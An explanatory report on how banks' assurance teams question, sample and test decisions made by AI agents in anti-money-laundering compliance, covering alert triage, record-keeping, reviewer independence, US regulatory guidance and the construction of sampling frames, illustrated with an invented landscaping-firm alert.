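# How assurance teams question and sample-check AI decisions in compliance work

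## AI decisions in compliance and the people who check them

Compliance is the work of keeping an organisation within the laws and rules that apply to it. In a bank, much of this work consists of a very large number of small decisions, such as whether a payment looks like money laundering, whether a customer's name matches one on a sanctions list, or whether a new client is who they claim to be. Software has long picked out the cases that need a decision. Banks now also let AI systems make some of the decisions and record the reasons. Bank staff then check a sample of the results, because the bank is accountable to its regulator for every decision, whether a person or an AI system made it.

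The Basel Committee's guidance *Compliance functions* (2026) uses the term "compliance function" for any staff with compliance responsibilities, wherever they sit in the organisation. They advise managers on the rules, train employees, assess risks and test whether the bank is following its own procedures. The Committee, the group of supervisors that sets international banking standards, wants them to be independent of the business they check and able to open any record they need.

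### The path of an alert

In an invented example, a landscaping firm deposits $9,400, $9,600 and $9,300 in cash at its bank on three days in one week. Two days later it wires $27,000 to a supplier abroad. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to avoid the report is called structuring. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for repeated deposits just under the limit, so it produces an alert, a notice that a customer or transaction may need examination.

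An AI agent, a language model that can retrieve records and work through several steps on its own, gathers the evidence. It pulls the customer file, which records what the firm does and how much cash the bank expects from it, along with the account history, any earlier alerts and whatever it can find about the supplier. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported First National Bank of Omaha's claim that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The bank's figure measures speed, not how often the decisions are right.

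The agent then chooses a disposition, which is the decision on the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for this step in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, with three possible dispositions: dismiss, monitor or escalate. Each comes with a rationale, the written reasons linked to items of evidence. For the landscaping firm, the agent chooses to close the alert. Its rationale is that the deposits fit the seasonal cash income of a landscaping business, the supplier sells garden machinery, and the customer has no history of structuring.

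Several components may share a compliance decision. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system for cryptocurrency transactions in which one agent gathered evidence and another looked up regulations. A language model then gave a verdict, and a gate checked it against the cited rules. A separate fixed rule could flag a case regardless of the language model's verdict. The component that writes the reasons may therefore have had no part in the decision, so assurance teams have reason to test whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it names what actually determined the outcome.

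If the agent closes the alert, the matter usually ends there. If it escalates the alert, a human investigator takes over. Bretton AI (2026), a vendor, says its agents complete the high-volume first-level reviews while people lead the difficult second-level ones. The investigator's findings go to a person or committee authorized to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN is the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US anti-money-laundering law. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents an AI system that drafts the report's narrative for a human to finish, and cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes.

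*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual that US bank examiners use, includes the deadlines for filing a suspicious activity report. A bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect that the activity meets the legal definition of suspicious, not when the alert is raised. The bank must then keep the report and its supporting documents for five years, and may not tell the customer that it has filed.

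A decision not to file needs much less paperwork. The FFIEC manual advises banks to record the specific reason, but a banner on the same page directs examiners to newer answers issued in October 2025 by FinCEN and the bank regulators, including the credit union regulator NCUA (2025). According to the text in Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*, FinCEN encourages but does not require banks to document these decisions, and "a short, concise statement" is usually enough. The paragraphs of reasoning that an AI system attaches to each closure can therefore go well beyond what regulators ask for, and their practical value is to whoever has to check the closure later.

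### Other decisions of the same kind

Many kinds of compliance work involve a case, a decision and some written reasons. In sanctions screening, the system decides whether "A. Karimov" on a payment is the A. Karimov on a government list. A customer due diligence file sets out who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business, what the account is for and how risky the relationship looks. Banks and brokers search staff emails and chats for signs of misconduct, and someone has to close the resulting alerts or pass them on. Insurers sort claims into those to pay, refuse or investigate.

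These outputs feed into one another. The prototype in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) covers customer onboarding, transaction monitoring, alert triage, investigation and reporting, so an early mistake becomes evidence for later decisions. If the due diligence file wrongly states that the landscaping firm takes a lot of cash, every later alert about its cash deposits becomes easier to close, and each closure will look well supported.

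### Who checks the decisions

Banks divide responsibility for controlling risk among three "lines of defence". In the Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), the first line is the business units that deal with customers. The second line includes the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work, whose duties include testing samples for compliance and alerting senior management or the board to serious failures. Internal audit, the third line, evaluates the other two, including the quality of the compliance department's oversight.

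The division between the first and second lines is less clear in practice. Vendors tend to place alert handling in the first line, but the Basel Committee has the anti-money-laundering officer, who is in the second line, assess the alerts that the monitoring system generates. A compliance department that closes alerts and also samples the closures is checking its own work. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority complained in a 2021 letter, reposted by Comsure (2022), that firms often blur first-line and second-line responsibilities. An AI system adds a further complication if the compliance department chose it, wrote its instructions and now has to judge its output.

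Three kinds of check run across these lines, and people often confuse their names. The clearest side-by-side account is Berkovic's *AML Quality Assurance*, written for Sphinx, which sells AI agents for this work. The official guidance supports the main distinctions.

| Check | When | Who does it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Before a decision is final | The operating team | To stop a faulty decision from taking effect |
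| Quality assurance | Afterwards, on a sample of finished decisions | Usually the compliance department | To measure how often decisions followed policy |
| Independent testing | Periodically | Internal audit, outside auditors or other qualified people with no part in the work | To judge whether the whole programme is adequate, including its quality assurance |

Unit21's *Quality Control (QC)*, the documentation for a compliance software product, distinguishes quality control from quality assurance by timing, calling the first a "blocking" function and the second a "lookback" one. A colleague can read a human analyst's decision before it becomes final. That is hard to do when a system closes thousands of alerts a day, unless the blocking check is itself automated. Quality assurance may then be the first time a person reads the case. Berkovic also gives quality assurance extra weight because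 US model risk guidance now excludes generative AI.

A second reader does not guarantee much. Abrigo, another software vendor, describes a bank that regulators penalised after it failed to file complete and timely reports on roughly $100 million of suspicious activity. The bank nominally had a second check, since its three analysts did quality control on one another, but each of them also reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day.

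Independent testing has the strictest rules about who may do it. Under the FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, testers report directly to the board or to a committee made up mainly or entirely of outside directors. A small bank may use its own staff if they are not involved in the function being tested. No regulation sets the frequency, but the FFIEC gives every 12 to 18 months as an example and mentions significant changes in systems or processes as a reason to test. Replacing analysts with an AI agent would seem to be such a change. The FFIEC suggests examining reports that the bank has filed or prepared as one way to judge how it handles suspicious activity. That alone would not reveal reports the bank failed to write. In the accompanying procedures, the FFIEC also tells examiners to consider whether the testing covered alert management and filing decisions.

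Checks like these are also used outside banking. The UK government's *Quality Assurance Regime* is written for disclosure units, the police teams that decide what local information belongs on a criminal-record check. It recommends an end-to-end review of at least 5% of closed cases, covering the quality of the reasoning behind each step.

### Two kinds of error

A disposition can be wrong in two ways. A wrong closure, or false negative, is an alert that the system closed but should have escalated. A needless escalation sends a harmless case to an investigator. Needless escalations waste time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an estimate from the software company Nasdaq Verafin that false positives take up around 27% of the hours of teams working against financial crime. But the bank can detect and count needless escalations, because an investigator opens each case, finds nothing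 and closes it.

Once a bank closes an alert, nobody normally looks at it again. A launderer has no reason to complain, and an honest customer never learns that the alert existed. If closing the alert was a mistake, the error may surface when the same customer triggers another alert, the police make an enquiry, or a regulator orders the bank to review its old cases, but this can take years or never happen. Other industries differ in which mistakes stay hidden. In insurance, customers usually protest when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, but a fraudster whose claim was paid keeps quiet.

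Community Federal Savings Bank, a New York bank with about $866 million in assets, used an automated system to triage alerts. In its April 2026 *Consent Order*, the bank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that deficiencies in the system's logic, data and methodology had led it to close alerts that it should have escalated. The system closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received. The OCC also found that the internal auditor had failed to identify weaknesses in the compliance programme and had not effectively tested its high-risk areas. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC does not describe the technology, which may have been a set of fixed rules, or say how many alerts were wrongly closed. Under the order, an outside consultant must review historical activity, including alerts that the system closed, according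 to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. The bank told the newspaper that it had begun improving its compliance work well before the order.

Mistakes made before an alert is created are even harder to see. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the brokerage UBS Financial Services admitted that an Excel report had undercounted the value of customers' foreign currency wires for roughly two years. The report should have flagged households that sent or received more than the equivalent of $300,000 in a month, but it missed hundreds of transactions. Because these transactions never produced alerts, even a perfect check of every closed alert would not have found the problem.

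UBS's response to the fault is a warning that a second check finds errors only if it is better than the first. Staff discovered the fault in late 2020 but took no immediate steps to find out how much the firm had missed. About two months later, after an inquiry from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, the firm began an internal review of the missed transactions, which led to no suspicious activity reports. FinCEN then looked at some of the customers involved and found investigations that had failed to address the main concern. In one, the main reason for escalating the alert was that nobody knew who had sent certain wires, but the investigator never obtained the sender's identity.

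The best recent figures on how often AI systems make each kind of error come from a vendor's benchmark. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reported that Bretton AI had tested 14 leading models on 79 alert investigations. The models matched human analysts' decisions 65% of the time. To pass a case, a model also had to produce an accurate and defensible record, and the best model passed 43% of cases. Eight of the 14 missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. Bretton sells AI services to banks and has a commercial interest in how general-purpose models compare. The human decisions it used as the standard can also be wrong. An error rate on 79 test cases does not apply directly to a particular bank, whose alerts may be much easier or harder.

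In one quarter, the invented bank's AI closes 200,000 alerts. It should have sent 400 of them (0.2%), including the landscaping firm's, to an investigator. The bank does not know how many closures are wrong, and every closed file has a plausible rationale. A reviewer picking files at random would have to read 500, on average, to find one wrong closure. Reading every file is hardly an option because, at an assumed 20 minutes each, it would take about 140 people working full time for the whole quarter.

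The 400 are cases that a competent reviewer would have escalated, which takes less evidence than filing a report or proving a crime. Reviewers will disagree about some of them. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for making it.

### Reading the files and questioning the system

An assurance team, meaning any group that does quality assurance, compliance testing or internal audit, can examine a decision by reading the evidence, disposition, rationale and log of steps that the system recorded. It can also interrogate the system, which means putting questions and controlled tests to it and observing how it responds. The simplest form is asking the system to explain a closure, though someone has to check the explanation too.

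In a controlled test, Chaughule and colleagues replaced one component's recorded output and reran the rest of the system to see whether the decision changed. The design in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* lets a tester remove or swap individual items of evidence. Berkovic points out that testers can also run an AI agent on identical or nearly identical cases to see whether its decisions are consistent, which is impractical with people.

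The agent's rationale for closing the landscaping firm's alert was seasonal cash income. To test this, a tester might change one line in the customer file to make the business an online consultancy, which has no obvious reason to handle cash, and submit the alert again. If the agent still closes it, the seasonal income probably did not decide the original case.

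## How assurance work is being reorganised

To run the consultancy test on the landscaping firm's alert, a tester has to find the customer record exactly as the agent read it, submit the altered copy to the same version of the model under the same instructions, and make sure the test does not close a real alert. Reviewers rarely had to do any of this when checking human analysts. They read the finished file and, if something was unclear, asked the person who wrote it.

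Few banks have published details of how they have reorganised this work, and much of the advice comes from vendors and consultants, who suggest arrangements rather than describe existing ones. Still, it is fairly clear from the tests what a checker needs, and bank supervisors have begun to list similar needs.

### What the bank has to keep

The bank has to be able to reconstruct what an AI system received and did when it made a decision, whereas the case file and the analyst's name are usually enough for a human decision. The reconstruction includes the system's tool calls, which are requests it sends to other programs, such as a search of the bank's past alerts.

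| Record | Contents for the landscaping firm's alert | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bank's standing instructions and the text of the alert | Nobody can tell a bad instruction from a good one that the agent ignored |
| Model version | The exact release of the language model, and its settings | A rerun may use a newer model, so a different answer proves little |
| Evidence retrieved | The customer file and account history as they stood that day | The reviewer judges the closure on facts the agent never had |
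| Tool calls | Each search the agent made and what came back | The rationale mentions no earlier alerts, and nobody knows whether the agent looked |
| Output | The disposition and rationale, before and after any human edits | The reviewer credits the agent with somebody's corrections |

The evidence behind an AI agent's decision is easy to lose, because a link to a customer file opens the current version. Suppose an agent closes an alert on a firm in April, when the file gives the firm's expected cash income as $40,000 a month. In May someone corrects that to $10,000. A reviewer who opens the file in June will think the agent was careless, although its reasoning fitted the figure it had. The actual mistake was in the customer file, and the reviewer will miss it unless the bank saved a dated copy.

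Even complete records do not guarantee that a rerun will repeat the decision. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can close an alert on one run and escalate it on the next. If the agent escalates the landscaping firm's alert in three reruns out of ten, the original closure depended partly on chance.

Full records of closed alerts are cheap to store. At an assumed 200 kilobytes per alert, the invented bank's 200,000 closures take up 40 gigabytes a quarter, which would fit on a phone. Protecting privacy is harder, because every record is full of personal and financial details. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners looking at banks' use of AI, touches on this problem. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's data controls may extend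 to the new data that an AI system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. The summary also lists data minimisation, retention and deletion among the privacy considerations. A bank therefore has to decide how long to keep the full record of a harmless customer's closed alert. Deleting it early protects the customer but prevents anyone from rerunning the case if the bank finds a fault in the agent two years later.

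### Who draws the sample and who queries the system

In a human operation, a team leader can pull the files for review. With an AI system, the operating team may export a list of the agent's closures and accidentally leave some out, such as alerts that a fallback rule closed after the agent failed halfway. It is safer for the assurance team to draw its own sample from the system's logs. To do this, the team needs someone who can query a database, and standing permission to do so without going through the people whose work is under review.

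Questioning the system requires a different kind of access. Under the OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may document who or what can invoke an agent, which data and systems it can reach, and what actions it can take. Testers need to be listed among those who can invoke the agent. They also need a separate copy of it with no connection to live accounts, so that a test case about a made-up landscaping firm isn't sent to a real investigator. They should not have permission to edit the agent's instructions.

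If a vendor runs the model, some of this assurance work depends on the contract. The bank may need the vendor to keep old versions available, give notice before an update and let it run test cases. If the bank asks for these only after finding a problem, the version that closed the alerts may no longer exist.

Someone also has to answer for the agent's performance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, challenges banks to name a person, rather than a committee or department, who is accountable for each AI agent in a critical process. In the OCC framework's milder version, a bank may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. Naming one person helps an assurance team because a finding about wrong closures then goes to someone with the authority to change or stop the agent.

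The skills that teams need are changing too, though less than might be expected. Someone has to understand prompts, logs and sampling, but deciding whether a garden machinery supplier explains a $27,000 wire abroad still takes a person who knows how launderers disguise payments as trade. One person seldom has both kinds of knowledge, so a team will probably need to pair investigators with data analysts. In Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), produced with the software vendor konaAI, compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders reported lack of expertise, poor data and employees' unmanaged use of AI among the difficulties they faced.

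### How often the checks run

A bank can review human analysts once a quarter because their mistakes are mostly independent. If one analyst in a team of 40 misunderstands a rule, the error affects about a fortieth of the alerts, whereas an agent that makes the same error repeats it on every alert it handles.

The invented bank's agent closes about 2,200 alerts a day. Suppose an update on the first day of the quarter makes it accept seasonal income too readily as an explanation for cash. If the assurance team checks only at the end of the quarter, the agent will have closed nearly 200,000 alerts with the fault in place. A weekly check would cut that to about 15,000, provided the sample is large enough to reveal the fault.

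Checks on fixed dates are a poor match for this kind of error, because the risk jumps whenever somebody changes something. An extra check makes sense after a new model version, an edited instruction, a new source of customer data, or a new monitoring rule that sends the agent unfamiliar types of alert. The OCC framework takes a similar approach. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after material changes, and may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes, how unpredictable it is and how much it relies on models that a third party keeps updating.

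The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Average performance alone would be misleading here. If 400 of 200,000 closures were wrong, a dashboard would still show 99.8% accuracy.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. "Human in the loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human on the loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Having a human in the loop for every closure would require the 140 or so full-time readers that the bank could not afford. A human on the loop costs less, but this works only if that person sees errors soon enough to act, so the timing of quality assurance is part of the control. Some banks may prefer to have a second AI system read every output, but that raises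 other problems.

### Independence

Assurance staff soon know more than anyone about how the agent goes wrong, so managers will want their help fixing it. Using their knowledge this way is sensible, but it can ruin the next check.

Part of the problem is self-interest, because people are slow to find fault with their own work. Shared assumptions matter as much, even when everyone is honest. If the assurance team wrote the instruction that seasonal businesses often have irregular cash income, it will probably agree with the agent's decision to close the landscaping firm's case. Because the reviewer and the agent are applying the same idea, their agreement adds very little evidence that the decision was right.

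A bank can also get the error rate wrong by testing a repaired agent on the same sample it used for the repair. At the invented bank's error rate, the team would expect to find about six wrong closures in a random sample of 3,000. Suppose it finds six, rewrites the instructions until the agent escalates all of them, reruns the same 3,000 alerts and finds no errors. The bank might then report an error rate of zero, but the team fitted the new instructions to those six cases. The 394 wrong closures outside the sample may have different causes, and the new instructions may have created errors elsewhere. To measure the repaired agent's error rate, the bank needs a fresh sample, preferably judged by people who did not work on the repair.

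A workable division is for the assurance team to report what went wrong and for the system's owner to decide how to fix it. The team can report that the agent ignores the customer's line of business, but if it also drafts the instruction meant to correct this, it becomes one of the system's designers and would be checking its own work. A compliance department that wrote the bank's alert-handling procedure has the same conflict. It can check whether the agent follows the procedure, but someone else has to judge whether the procedure is any good.

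Internal auditors have to stay out of the function they test, and their recent work also limits what they should audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's standard-setting body, presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An auditor who helps configure an AI agent in March should therefore leave its September audit to a colleague.

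Under strict separation, testers never work with the system, so they may not understand it well enough to find its faults. Separation is harder for small banks, where the one person who understands the agent may be the compliance officer who set it up. Such a bank can let that officer run the routine quality assurance, record the conflict of interest in the results, and pay an outsider to do the independent test.

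Demands on internal audit may also be growing. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (March 2026) reported warnings from risk managers that the US was replacing supervisors with auditors and that this could compromise independence. If supervisors rely more on a bank's own auditors, people outside the bank will find it harder to detect a conflict of interest in its audit department.

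### What regulators have asked for

In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or OCC Bulletin 2026-13, introduced the guidance, which was written jointly with the Federal Reserve, which calls it SR 26-2, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

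A single alert can therefore pass through systems that the guidance treats differently. A fixed rule that flags repeated deposits just under $10,000 is probably not a model, but a statistical score that ranks customers by risk is. The agent that reads the score and closes the alert is also out of scope, even though it makes the most important decision.

The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing model risk in banks' anti-money-laundering systems, so an assurance manual that still cites it as authority is out of date. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

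None of this exempts an AI agent from scrutiny. Banks are legally required to have an anti-money-laundering programme, with independent testing, whatever technology they use. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* adds that the agencies expected existing governance practices to inform the controls on the excluded tools. A bank could reasonably use the guidance's approach to conventional vendor models, which is to validate the product, monitor it in use and document any customisation.

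Examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026 they had started to raise its use in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

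The OCC's own framework followed on 4 November. Its title comes from a recent executive order, and "super intelligence" here means roughly what most people call AI. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It groups 16 components under six headings. The last heading, assurance, covers testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge.

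The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, an agent that drafts a summary for an investigator needs lighter checks than one that closes the alert itself, even if both run on the same language model.

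The framework creates no new requirements. It often uses "may" and "could", and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. But a bank can use it to anticipate an examiner's questions. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which in compliance work is called quality control.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has addressed human oversight and the performance of AI systems in its 2026 work on sound practices. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to publish examples of good and poor practice in this area. Examples could be more useful to an assurance team than general principles, since nearly every bank can claim some kind of human oversight.

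Drug manufacturing is a useful comparison because US regulations make a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter about AI-written manufacturing documents. The agency uses such letters to notify companies of significant violations and ask for corrections.

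An error in a manufacturing procedure can recur in every batch that follows it, so the quality unit has to approve the procedure before anyone uses it. Sampling a few procedures afterwards would not be enough. The closest equivalent in a bank is the agent's standing instructions. A bank can sample the 200,000 closures, but someone should read every line of the instructions before the agent goes live.

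### What surveys can tell

Compliance Week and konaAI surveyed 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% said they had a strong governance framework in place. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "strong", and konaAI has an interest in showing that governance lags behind AI use. Even so, respondents had little reason to understate their own controls, so the true share with strong governance may be lower.

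Klokner (2026) wrote in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal audit often finds errors after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. In August, Hodge (2026) reported in *Execs distrust AI outputs after internal audit flags errors* on the loss of confidence that can follow. Internal audit is doing its job when it catches these errors, but each one has already got past quality control and quality assurance. Surveys also can't count the wrong closures that nobody has found.

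Compliance teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, November 2026). The ratio matches a survey by Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information, which the trade magazine EHS Today had covered three weeks earlier in *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026). In that survey, 37% of teams that skip verification entirely reported a fine, compared with 13% of other teams. The respondents were 273 senior decision makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and environment, health and safety, all at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees.

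Enhesa asked about AI-generated regulatory guidance, such as a summary of what a new chemicals rule requires, which is quite different from closing alerts. EHS Today also reported that 40% of teams "always or often" act on such guidance without expert review, and that 56% had suffered a negative outcome from incorrect or unverified AI output. The 40% may include teams that verify some of their work, so it is not the share that skips verification entirely.

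The survey's figures show a correlation between checking AI output and fewer fines, but they do not support the magazine's headline, which presents checking as the cause. Suppose checking has no effect on fines, and badly run companies have a 45% chance of a fine while well-run companies have a 5% chance. If 80% of the teams that skip checks are in badly run companies, their rate of fines is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5%, or 37%. If only 20% of the teams that check are in badly run companies, their rate is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5%, or 13%. These rates match the survey's, even though checking has no effect in this example.

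Real companies differ in many other ways that could affect both figures, such as their industry, the number of countries they work in and how much they spend on compliance. A fine may have nothing to do with AI, or may be for conduct from before the company used it. Catching errors probably prevents some fines, but the survey cannot show how often, and Enhesa benefits if readers assume it happens very often.

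A large bank could use its own alerts to get better evidence on whether weekly checks reduce wrong closures. It might introduce the checks in half of its regions, chosen at random, and apply the resulting fixes only there. After six months, reviewers who did not know which regions had the checks would examine closed alerts from every region and count those closed wrongly. Fines would be a poor measure because most banks receive too few to compare.

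## Choosing which decisions can be sampled

To review closed alerts, a team first needs a list of them, called the sampling frame. This list often differs from the population, which is all the decisions the team wants to learn about. Suppose the invented bank's list contains only the 200,000 alerts that its AI agent closed. A random sample from it gives an error rate for those closures, but not for alerts that people closed, alerts that a backup rule closed after the agent crashed, or payments that never raised an alert. A larger sample from the same list wouldn't cover these cases either.

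Financial auditors have the same problem when they look for sales that a company left out of its accounts, because a sample of the recorded sales cannot contain them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors of US public companies, and its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires them to select from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents. In a bank, the closest equivalents are the monitoring system's log of the alerts it raised and the underlying payment records.

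Bank examiners work under a similar limit. In a hypothetical case from the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), examiners want to test a bank's handling of claims about electronic transfers over the past 12 months, but skip those internal audit has already tested. Their result then applies only to the remaining claims. The OCC also warns examiners not to estimate an error rate from a sample they picked by judgement. A team that reads the 50 closures it considers most worrying may well find serious mistakes, but it cannot use them to estimate the error rate among the other 199,950.

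### Reconciling the list

The assurance team can start with the number of alerts that the monitoring system generated, taken from that system and not from the software in which the agent works. It then accounts for every alert. For the invented bank's quarter, the result might look like this:

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| The agent closed it | 200,000 |
| The agent escalated it | 18,000 |
| A backup rule closed it after the agent failed | 1,800 |
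| A person closed it | 9,000 |
| A person escalated it | 500 |
| Still open at the end of the quarter | 1,700 |
| No recorded outcome | 600 |
| **Total generated** | **231,600** |

The assurance team needs to find out why the 600 alerts have no outcome before it starts sampling. Perhaps the software correctly merged 450 of them with other alerts as duplicates, and the other 150 were lost when an overnight transfer failed. Nobody made a decision on those 150, so a review of decisions would miss them. The bank has to investigate them now, like any other alert.

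The team should match alert numbers one by one, which takes a simple database query. Comparing totals alone would miss a transfer that drops 150 alerts and copies another 150 twice, because the count stays the same. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15* similarly requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company gives them, or to test the company's controls over that information.

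People can also shorten a list before anyone reviews it. Berkovic recounts FinCEN's March 2026 case against the brokerage Canaccord Genuity, in which an employee in their first weeks on the desk had to review a daily report of 50,000 lines. Without guidance from a supervisor, the employee used trial and error to find filter settings that made the report manageable. A quality check on the remaining lines could have found them all handled correctly, but it would not have covered the lines the filters removed.

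### Failed runs and missing files

An agent may work on the same alert more than once, for example if it times out while waiting for an account history and starts again. Some software keeps only the last result. If the agent decides to escalate an alert but crashes before saving that decision, and then closes the alert on the second attempt, the record looks like an ordinary closure. The sampling frame should list each alert once, so that repeated runs do not raise its chance of selection, and should link it to the logs of every run.

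Failed runs are worth sampling because customers with long histories and many counterparties are probably more likely to cause a timeout, and some of them will be hard cases for the same reason. If 5% of the 1,800 backup closures were wrong, they would add 90 wrong closures to the agent's 400, an increase of more than a fifth from a group that makes up less than 1% of automatic closures.

A similar problem arises when a reviewer selects a closure and finds that the bank did not save the evidence. Suppose 6 closures in a sample of 300 lack evidence, and one of the other 294 is wrong. If the team leaves out the 6, it reports an error rate of about 0.3%. If all 6 were also wrong, the rate would be 7 in 300, or 2.3%. When testing whether staff followed a control, auditors under the PCAOB standard ordinarily count such items as failures and consider why they could not examine them. An assurance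 team would do better to report these closures separately than to call them wrong, because a closure without evidence may still have been correct. It should not replace them with files that are easier to read.

### When a change starts a new population

Each entry in the sampling frame also needs to list the versions of the model, prompt and monitoring rules used for that decision. Otherwise the team may average results from two systems that behave differently.

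Suppose the bank installed a new model two-thirds of the way through the quarter. The old model closed about 133,000 alerts and got 0.1% of them wrong, while the new one closed 67,000 and got 0.4% wrong. Together they made about 400 wrong closures, a rate of 0.2%, which is double the old model's rate and half the new model's. If the new model closes another 200,000 alerts next quarter, the bank should expect about 800 wrong closures.

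In an OCC example of a comparable change, a bank changed its controls over property appraisals six months ago. Examiners who want to know whether the new controls work define the population as mortgages made since then. Auditors of automated financial controls can test a control thoroughly in one year and do less work in the next two, but Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, advises setting a new baseline after a significant configuration change.

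Some edits don't need a new population. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt probably won't change any decisions, but a new instruction on seasonal businesses could change thousands. The bank can compare versions by running several hundred old alerts through both. If the old version gives a different decision on 2% of alerts when rerun, and the new version differs from the old one on 9%, the bank has good reason to treat their decisions as separate populations. The team should also compare results by type of alert, because an overall figure can miss a change that affects only one type, such as cash deposits.

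Changes elsewhere in the bank can also affect the agent's error rate. A new monitoring rule gives the agent a different mix of alerts, so its error rate may shift even if the agent itself hasn't changed. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, reports in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) that a few banks lost track of critical data while changing their core banking systems, which could cause long gaps in monitoring. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells banks to test their monitoring programmes before and after implementation and to document the detection scenarios in use. Those documents help an assurance team date the boundary between one population of decisions and the next.

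Splitting the population means reviewing more decisions in total, because each part needs its own sample and a smaller part does not need a much smaller sample. A bank that rewrites its prompt every week would have 13 populations in a quarter and could sample few of them properly. If it released the changes in monthly batches, it would have three.

### Closed alerts and escalated alerts

Once the sampling frame is complete, the team should spend most of its effort on closures, because nobody else is likely to look at them again. Berkovic recommends a separate sampling plan for alerts that a system closes automatically, so that results for human decisions do not obscure the results for those alerts.

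One bank in the HKMA's 2024 review used a machine-learning model to give every alert a risk score. Staff reviewed the high-risk alerts, and the system closed the low-risk ones subject to sample checks. The bank tracked the percentage of alerts that the system had wrongly closed. The HKMA presents this as a good use of the technology but doesn't give the percentage, so the example shows that a bank can measure wrong closures but leaves open how common they were.

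Escalated alerts also need to be sampled, though the sample can be smaller. One reason is that the bank cannot calculate from closures alone what share of the alerts that deserved escalation the agent missed. The invented bank's agent wrongly closed 400 alerts, which is 0.2% of its closures. Suppose a sample suggests that 3,600 of its 18,000 escalations were justified. Then 4,000 alerts deserved escalation, and the agent missed 10% of them. The bank would be right to worry more about the 10% than the 0.2%.

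The sample also shows how many escalations were needless. Investigators' decisions to close escalated alerts give a rough count, but those decisions can be wrong too. US examiners allow for this under the FFIEC procedures by reviewing decisions not to file a suspicious activity report, among other items, for a sample of customers.

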